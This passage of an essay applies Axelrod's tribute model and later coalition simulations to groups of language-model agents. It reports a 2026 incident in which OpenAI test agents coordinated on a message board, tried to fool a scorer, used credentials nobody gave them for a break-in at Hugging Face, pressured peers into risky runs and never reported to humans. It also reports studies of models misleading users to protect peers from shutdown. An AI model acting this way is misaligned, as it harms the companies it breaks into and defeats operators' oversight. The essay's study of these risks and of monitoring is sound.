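The biggest change is that the leader can decide for everyone, which no actor in Axelrod's clusters can do. Burguillo wrote this power into the program, so it isn't emergent, but that matters less to engineers, who need a system that works.

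Salazar and colleagues present the tribute model itself as a way to promote cooperation, in which leaders command coalitions and guarantee good behaviour. That description fits Burguillo's model much better than Axelrod's. Salazar and colleagues also cite Axelrod for the danger that high taxes bankrupt the members and bring down the coalition. In Axelrod's runs, though, poor members stayed in their clusters, and war caused the great collapse.

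Burguillo's design also assumes cooperation inside a coalition, because a member can't disobey. The simulations instead test whether agents join and stay. The leader spends none of the tax on enforcing the rules. *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2023) studies a different arrangement, in which a uniform tax helps pay for punishing defectors.

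### From the grid to realistic networks

On the grid, the agents eventually formed a single coalition. They scored about 99% of what they would have got if they and all their neighbours had cooperated, and paid less than 1% in tax.

Salazar and colleagues tested the same rules on two kinds of network that resemble real social and computer networks. In a small-world network, each agent has about ten neighbours, many of whom are linked to each other, and a few links connect distant parts of the network. In a scale-free network, most agents have few links, but a few hubs have many, around 150 in these simulations. For each experiment, the researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 agents for up to 20,000 steps.

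The small-world agents split into about 60 coalitions, which constantly lost and gained members. Members scored about 36% of the maximum before tax, but leaders took about 44% of those points, which left members with only about 20% of the maximum. If every agent had defected all the time, each would have scored 33%, so the coalitions produced hardly any benefit and the tax left members worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

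On scale-free networks, one coalition formed quickly, usually around a hub, but about 18% of the agents were outside it at any time. The tax was again about 44%, and agents kept about half of the maximum, which works out to about 89% before tax. The agents cooperated, but the leader took much of the gain.

### New rules for joining

Salazar and colleagues traced the splintering on small-world networks to the rule that lets an agent with an average score join a neighbour to which it is committed. Neighbours in these networks are closely linked, so an agent that left a coalition usually went straight back to it, and the agents never moved to larger coalitions.

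Without this rule, a single coalition formed and the tax fell to about 5%. In a small-world network, all agents have about the same number of links, so any of them can become a leader. The researchers compare the resulting competition to a price war.

The same change made things worse on scale-free networks, where agents that left stayed out longer. About a third of the agents were now independent at any time. The tax stayed at 44%, presumably because few agents had enough links to compete with the leading hub.

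The researchers also removed the two rules that let dissatisfied members switch coalitions or leave. Instead, a leader with a poor score disbands its coalition, which frees all the members at once. With this change, a single coalition formed about 12.5% sooner on small-world networks and 50% sooner on scale-free ones.

None of the remaining rules used commitment, so the engineers removed it and concluded that coalitions can form without it. That conclusion applies to their design but not to Axelrod's tribute model, where commitment determines who helps whom. In their design, the leader's orders determine this.

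### Who sets the tax?

The second change let members resist high taxes. In the earlier versions, members paid whatever the leader charged, and many departures were random. Salazar and colleagues gave each member its own limit on the tax it would accept and its own probability of leaving if the leader charged more.

Agents learn these numbers from each other. At each step, an agent has a 20% chance of sending its pair of numbers and its score to others. An agent that receives several pairs adopts the one from the highest scorer. Very occasionally, an agent changes its numbers at random.

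The leader sets the tax, but a leader that charges more than the members accept soon loses them, so the researchers describe the members as setting the tax by consensus. On small-world networks, members came to leave with a probability of about 55% when the tax was too high, and leaders charged only about 2.5%.

These are the approximate results at each stage:

| Network | Rules | Coalitions | Agents outside | Tax | Score after tax, as a share of the maximum |
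|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Burguillo's | 1 | Not given | Under 1% | 99% |
| Small-world | Burguillo's | 60 | 5% | 44% | 20% |
| Small-world | New joining rules | 1 | Not given | 5% | 90% |
| Small-world | Members can refuse high taxes | 1 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 93% |
| Scale-free | Burguillo's | 1 | 18% | 44% | 50% |
| Scale-free | New joining rules | 1 | A third | 44% | Not given |
| Scale-free | Members can refuse high taxes | 1 | Very few | 20% | Not given |

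The right to leave protects members only to the extent that they have a better option. On scale-free networks, where few agents can compete with a hub, the leader still took 20%. Even a low rate makes the leader of a large coalition very rich. A leader with 995 members collects as much as 25 average members earn before tax if the rate is 2.5%, and as much as 199 earn if it is 20%.

Having one leader also creates a single point of failure. To test this, the researchers removed the leader after 4,000 steps, when the coalition was stable. All the members became independent at once and formed several small coalitions, most of which lasted fewer than 50 steps. A new single coalition formed within 100 steps on scale-free networks and within 600 on small-world ones, sooner than the first time, because the agents already had good estimates of what tax to accept and when to leave.

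The test covers a leader that crashes or that an attacker disables. A leader that stays in place and gives harmful orders is a harder case, because members judge it by its tax and their own scores and must obey it until they leave.

### Coalitions without leaders

Some of the same researchers later removed the leader. Peleteiro, Burguillo and colleagues (2013), in *Fostering cooperation through dynamic coalition formation and partner switching*, objected that leaders keep the taxes for themselves and ignore what members have learned from their own dealings. In their design, members vote on how to treat insiders and outsiders, and share all their points equally. Agents can also drop a bad neighbour and link to a new one.

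The game is now about trade, and some agents own a resource that they can keep or sell. Selling it counts as cooperation and keeping it counts as defection. In simulations of 400 agents, using coalitions and partner switching together raised scores by up to 30% over using neither, and by up to 15% over using only one.

The new design also beat the 2011 one, by a wider margin when more agents had resources to trade. But the researchers report this comparison only for scale-free networks, where the leader's tax had been highest. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing leaders.

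When fewer than 20% of agents owned a resource, about three-quarters of coalition members voted to trade with insiders, and most voted against trading with outsiders. Above that level, voting to trade with outsiders became more common. Burguillo's leaders always ordered defection against outsiders, but agents that could learn from experience often found that defecting didn't benefit them.

Under equal sharing, an agent that ignores the coalition's decisions still gets a share. These free riders reduced the gains by 14% to 33%, depending on how many there were. Members pushed them out, but agents in this model are anonymous, so a free rider could join another coalition.

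### From obedience to reputation

One approach is to let agents track each other's behaviour. Peleteiro, Burguillo and Chong did this in their 2014 paper, *Exploring Indirect Reciprocity in Complex Networks using Coalitions and Rewiring*, with coalitions whose only function is to share information. Members don't have to obey anyone, pay anything or even treat each other well.

The agents play a donation game in random pairs, where one agent can give up some of its own payoff to help the other. Helping raises its reputation by one point and refusing lowers it by one. Each agent has a minimum reputation that its partner must meet to get help. It knows the reputations of its neighbours and fellow members and treats everyone else's as zero. After each round, it copies the strategy of its most successful neighbour if that neighbour did better than it did.

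The agents became uncooperative without coalitions, even if they could switch neighbours. When they could form coalitions but not switch neighbours, they learned to cooperate on scale-free networks but not on small-world ones. When they could do both, they formed a single coalition and all adopted the same cooperative strategy on either type of network.

This cooperation may be fragile, though. In half of the ten runs reported for scale-free networks, the agents ended up helping almost anyone, whatever their reputation. An agent that never helped would do well in such a population, but none could appear because agents only copied strategies that a neighbour was already using.

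Peleteiro, Burguillo and colleagues (2015), in *Using reputation and adaptive coalitions to support collaboration in competitive environments*, applied the approach to online freelance work. A customer might want a book that needs a writer, a corrector and an illustrator. Coalitions compete for the job, and it usually goes to the one with the best reputation. Each coalition has a mediator, which picks the team and rates its work. After each job, the system updates the reputations of the coalition and its workers:

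new reputation = *α* × latest rating + (1 − *α*) × old reputation

Here *α* is the weight given to the latest job. Workers keep their personal reputations when they change coalitions, so a bad worker can't escape its record as the anonymous free riders could. The mediator resembles Burguillo's leader, but it earns a reward for each completed job instead of taxing its workers. Workers can leave to start their own coalitions, and a mediator can disband one that no longer wins work. The coalitions finished more than 80% of jobs on time even though only about 40% of agents were reliable.

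Burguillo and others also used coalitions for problems that don't involve selfish agents. *Evolutionary algorithms based on game theory and cellular automata with coalitions* (Dorronsoro, Burguillo and colleagues, 2013) added them to a search method in which possible solutions interact only with their neighbours and gradually improve. Letting solutions form coalitions worked better than fixed neighbourhoods on the paper's test problems. *Self-organizing Coalitions for Managing Complexity* (Burguillo, 2018) has chapters on optimisation and on predicting time series. Newer simulations of coalitions, such as *Digital Pantheon* (2026), use agents built on language models.

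## What could the model say about cooperating AI systems?

Some newer simulations of coalitions use language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or sending a message, and other software carries them out. Companies now run many of these agents side by side, and the agents sometimes help each other without being told to. At what point should we count a group of them as one actor?

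Nobody seems to have applied the tribute model to language-model agents in print, so any comparison is an inference. Axelrod's actors stand for states, but his three criteria (control over members, collective action and recognition by outsiders) don't depend on territory, and we can apply them to a real case.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks. It meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of these took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates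 AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. They expected an automated scorer to reject answers they had reached in the wrong way, so they looked for a general method of fooling it that would help them all. The agent that started the main board had a limited computing budget. After about ten hours, it handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

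The agents also developed rules. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding. A teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and took over the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

By Axelrod's criteria, the group did well on collective action but controlled its members less consistently. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the break-in took part in it. However, some agents ignored requests to hold off, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead.

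Members of this group did two things that Axelrod's actors cannot. They made some decisions jointly, by proposing a plan and waiting for vetoes. They also knew that they belonged to a group, which some of them called the "collective", and this knowledge changed what they did. So a group of AI agents can have some features of a single actor within days, without the long history of payments and wars that produces a cluster in the tribute model.

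The evidence has gaps. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to interpret the data, and that those agents sometimes missed evidence or confidently got things wrong.

### What would the agents own?

For AI agents, the closest equivalent of wealth in the tribute model is computing power, because an agent can't do anything without it. Money can buy more computing power, and access, such as a password or permission, determines what an agent can do with it.

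*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) assumes that an agent can belong to only one coalition during a task, because it has a limited computing budget and can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An actor on Axelrod's ring can belong to two clusters at once, since a commitment uses up no wealth until a fight begins. Coalitions of AI agents may therefore be more exclusive than Axelrod's clusters.

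These resources would work like wealth only if an agent could save them, spend them as it chose, and lose them to another agent. The July agents had little of this control. OpenAI set their budgets, and the founder of the board passed on its notes but not its budget. On 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the break-in, stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process had shut them down. An actor in the model gets its harvest every year whatever happens, but these agents could act only while someone else kept them running.

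They had more control over access. They found working credentials for Hugging Face that nobody had given them, and kept some access until the company locked them out.

An actor that pays 250 in tribute is 250 poorer, which is how tribute makes some actors rich and keeps others weak. Information works differently because an agent that shares a discovery still has it. The July agents exchanged more than 5,000 files, and this could make the whole group more capable without making any member weaker.

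### Would agents pay tribute?

No agent on the board seems to have paid another to avoid an attack. The nearest equivalent was pressure to make sacrifices. The successor appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their chances of passing. The recruiters mostly argued that these agents had little to lose and the group had much to gain.

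An older experiment, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to "pay or else". It tested whether language-model agents would behave as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes expected people to, by submitting to one ruler to escape a war of all against all. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date.

Nine agents each started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Each day, an agent could farm, propose a trade, donate something or rob another agent. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. If it resisted, the chance that agent *A* would beat agent *B* depended on their strengths, *s*:

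P(*A* wins) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*<sub>*A*</sub> − *s*<sub>*B*</sub>)</sup>)

If the victim conceded, the robber could take its food or land and was expected to protect it from others. Conceding was permanent, and anyone who already served the victim now served the robber too.

In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single ruler. Dai and colleagues also compared behaviour before and after this point across 85 runs with various settings:

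| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery attempts | 39% | 4% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31% | 1% |
| Farming | 48% | 74% |
| Trade offers | 13% | 23% |

The rules explain part of this. An agent that had conceded could never become independent again, so eight concessions were enough to put all nine agents under one ruler. Subordinates also couldn't refuse a superior, which prevented much of the resistance. The drop in robbery attempts is more informative, because a ruler and its subjects could have gone on robbing. But the agents were also instructed to value peace and stability, so even this result may come partly from the prompt.

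The agents submitted more readily than the odds justified. With the standard settings, strengths varied so little that the strongest of nine agents would typically beat the weakest in less than two-thirds of fights. Agents had instructions to concede only if they were sure they would rarely win, yet all but one eventually conceded. A target in the tribute model, by contrast, calculates exactly what it would lose.

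Permanent submission also helps explain why these agents ended up with one ruler, while Axelrod's ring usually splits in two. In the tribute model, the next fight can undo the commitment that a payment creates.

### Would agents remember who helped them?

Commitment in the tribute model is a record of past dealings. To have commitments of this kind, AI agents would need to recognise their partners, remember what those partners did, and treat them accordingly.

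In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, agents normally remembered their last 30 interactions. When they could remember only one day, they took more than 90 days on average to reach a single ruler, if they reached one at all. Across 83 runs, agents with longer memories tended to submit sooner (the correlation between memory length and the time needed to reach a single ruler was −0.38).

A language model doesn't normally learn from one run to the next unless the software around it saves a record and supplies it later. In July, the message board served as that record. Individual runs ended, but a later wave of agents found the board and adopted some of the methods on it. A group can therefore have a longer memory than any of its members, which isn't possible on Axelrod's ring, where the actors never die and each keeps its own commitments.

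An operator can delete a record kept outside the agents. On 6 July, after an earlier episode of this kind, OpenAI replaced the system that held the messages, which erased them. It restarted its experiments the next day, and within about 20 hours new agents were leaving each other messages again. Erasing all commitments in the tribute model would return the ring to its starting point, and clusters would take decades to form again. These agents started cooperating so quickly that past dealings can't have been the main reason they did.

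*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, reports the closest test of remembered help, which is whether one model will protect another from being shut down. The researchers told each of eight leading models about its past interactions with another model, but never told it to protect the other. All eight sometimes did so against their users' instructions, for example by giving misleading information. They did so more often for peers that had been cooperative, in up to 99% of cases.

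This looks like commitment that grows with past help. But the AI models also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative, so their commitment seems to start above zero, unlike that of Axelrod's actors. The AI models also read about the past dealings rather than taking part in them.

Models may protect AI peers for reasons other than loyalty between AI systems. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted the researchers as suggesting either "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or something like "AI solidarity". The first explanation would also apply to people, and when other researchers replaced the AI peer with a human employee facing dismissal, models protected the employee about as often.

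Commitment on the ring also spreads through third parties, because two actors that support the same ally in a fight become committed to each other. Language-model agents may form ties in a similar way. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) cites work by Papachristou and Yuan in which such agents tended to connect with their contacts' contacts, as people do. The agents also favoured others similar to themselves, which has no counterpart in the tribute model.

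Other experiments suggest that agents often cooperate without much history. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied one game about sharing a network and another in which competing sellers choose how much to produce. Agents tended to cooperate in both games if they had the opportunity. Sellers that cooperate can hold back production and raise prices, which can hurt buyers.

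The results depended on the prompt and the model, and an earlier experiment also found large differences between models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes this 2024 test, in which later generations of agents could inherit successful strategies. Agents based on Claude cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Those based on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those based on Gemini were often below 60%. Newer models have replaced these, so the exact rates matter less than the differences between models. Axelrod gave every actor the same rule for changing its commitments, and a model of AI agents probably couldn't do the same.

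### Who can reach whom, and who knows what?

Contiguity limits how far an actor on the ring can reach. For software, the equivalent of distance is which other systems an agent has permission to contact or log in to. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that one coordinating agent could in principle deal directly with every member of a group. That is closer to the version of the model without contiguity, but the results for that version conflict.

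Operators can restore the distance between AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose isolating markets for AI agents from the open internet, with approved gateways for data and human checks before anything an agent does affects the outside world. The July incident shows that a single gap can undo this kind of separation. OpenAI had put its agents in separate environments, but one service they all used was enough to connect 1,200 of them, whereas a new link on Axelrod's ring would connect only two actors.

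Axelrod hoped models like his would help find places where a small change could greatly improve the outcome. For AI agents, shared services of this kind are good candidates.

Actors in the tribute model also know everyone's wealth and commitments. Agents on the board could read every message but couldn't be sure who wrote it, because any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began adding cryptographic signatures, which show that two messages came from the same key-holder. By 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages between them. At least one agent apparently trusted a signature without checking it. Even a valid signature doesn't show whether the writer will keep a promise.

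The agents also shared a serious mistake. They spent days on ways to fool a scorer that they thought would read the record of their work, but according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer. Actors in the tribute model never misjudge an opponent's strength, but AI agents that act together can all hold the same false belief, especially if they get their information from each other.

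### A lasting bloc or a quarrelsome one?

The tribute model supports two predictions about such groups. One is that repeated joint action turns separate systems into a bloc that outsiders can no longer divide. On the ring, two actors who start with no commitment to each other reach 50% after fighting on the same side five times. AI agents can deal with each other thousands of times a day, so if their dealings create anything like commitment, a bloc could form quickly.

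Hammond and colleagues give some reasons why ties between AI systems might multiply. An AI system may prefer to deal with other AI systems because they respond faster, cost less or are easier to work with. Small changes in such a network can also add up and suddenly change how the whole network behaves.

A group may also become too useful to break up. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence, the ability to do any task that people routinely do, could first appear in a group of agents that each lack it. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and a fourth coordinates the work. Splitting up the group would destroy an ability that no member has alone, so the group's owners might be reluctant to do it even if they saw warning signs.

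The July agents give this prediction some support. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered reporting the others to humans, and none in which one did. Many agents recognised that the break-in was outside their task, but few held back because of it. One reasoned that it should continue partly because its peers were doing the same.

The other prediction is that a bloc made of ties between pairs will keep fighting within itself and getting drawn into its members' troubles. On the grid of 100 actors, most fights were between committed actors. The July agents also had internal conflicts. One found that another had apparently overwritten its work despite a request to hold off, and suspected it of recklessness or malice.

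The agents also showed something like overstretch. One with a very large remaining budget worried about ending its run early for the sake of an experiment, but others persuaded it to go ahead. Unlike the rich actor that lost its fortune in Axelrod's first population, this agent could have refused. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment removed its own test minutes before submitting its answer, because the danger to its task was too great.

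A group can also fail all at once. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, which would give them the same weaknesses. On Axelrod's ring, a cluster can survive the fall of its richest member. The break-in faded after its coordinators stopped running, but many other agents stopped at the same time, so losing the coordinators may not have been the cause.

The July incident fits the first prediction better on how fast a group can form and how few members defect. It is weak evidence about whether such a group would last, because it ended within days and nobody tried to bribe or persuade members to leave. The agents also had little reason to fight, since a method of fooling the scorer would have helped them all. Members of a cluster in the tribute model compete for wealth that only one of them can have. A fairer test of the second prediction would make agents share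 a fixed computing budget, so that each could continue only by using budget that another needed.

The biggest difference from the tribute model is that copies of one AI model may have compatible goals from the start. Tomašev and colleagues list this as an advantage that groups of AI agents have over groups of people. In August, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI executives' account of an earlier episode in May, in which the cooperating agents were iterations of a single model. The agents in July ran on more than one model, so identical copies aren't essential, but they may make cooperation easier. Axelrod's actors start with no commitments, and the tribute model explains how they acquire them. If copies start near 100% commitment, the tribute model can explain little except how they might lose that commitment. Its rules suggest that they could, at least without contiguity. Suppose all actors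 are fully committed to each other, and then a fight between 1 and 2 reduces their commitment to each other to 90%. If 2 then fights 3, actor 1 is no longer neutral and sides with 3, so one quarrel can begin to divide a united group. It is unknown whether copies of an AI model would react to a quarrel this way.

### Signs that a group is hardening

Axelrod's criteria suggest what to look for in a group of AI agents that is turning into a single actor:

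| Criterion | Ordinary cooperation | Sign of hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Control: little rebellion | Agents refuse requests from the group that conflict with their instructions | Agents follow the group's decisions even against their operators' instructions |
| Control: no separate foreign policy | Each agent makes its own arrangements with outsiders | Agents refer outside offers to the group, and keep to its answer |
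| Collective action: protection of the weak | Agents help when it costs them little | Agents with large budgets give them up to keep others running |
| Collective action: joint policy | Agents cooperate on a task they share | The same agents support each other across unrelated tasks |
| Recognition | Outsiders deal with each agent separately | Outsiders deal with a representative, whose promises bind every member |

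The July agents partly showed the first two signs. When one proposed emailing a real person for access to data, it asked the group for consent and dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it. The group's decision prevented harm in this case, but the agent had asked its peers for permission when it should have asked OpenAI. The agents got no recognition in Axelrod's sense, because Hugging Face cut off their access and didn't negotiate with them.

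These signs of control appear only when the group's wishes conflict with an agent's instructions, so measuring how much agents communicate won't be enough to detect them. Tomašev and colleagues' proposals include looking for stable groups that exchange a lot of data, and for tasks that a group can do but no single member can. Hammond and colleagues suggest monitoring clusters of AI agents and how often AI systems deal with each other compared with people. A company's well-behaved team of agents could score highly on all of these measures, since its job is to work together.

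Researchers could create such conflicts in a closed simulation. They could pair some agents with old partners and others with strangers, and give each agent a task that it can complete only by letting its partner fail. If agents give up their task more often for old partners, past dealings have created something like commitment, and operators could weaken it by changing the teams or deleting the records of those dealings. If agents do this just as often for strangers, the cause is more likely to be their training or the situation, and changing the teams would do little good.
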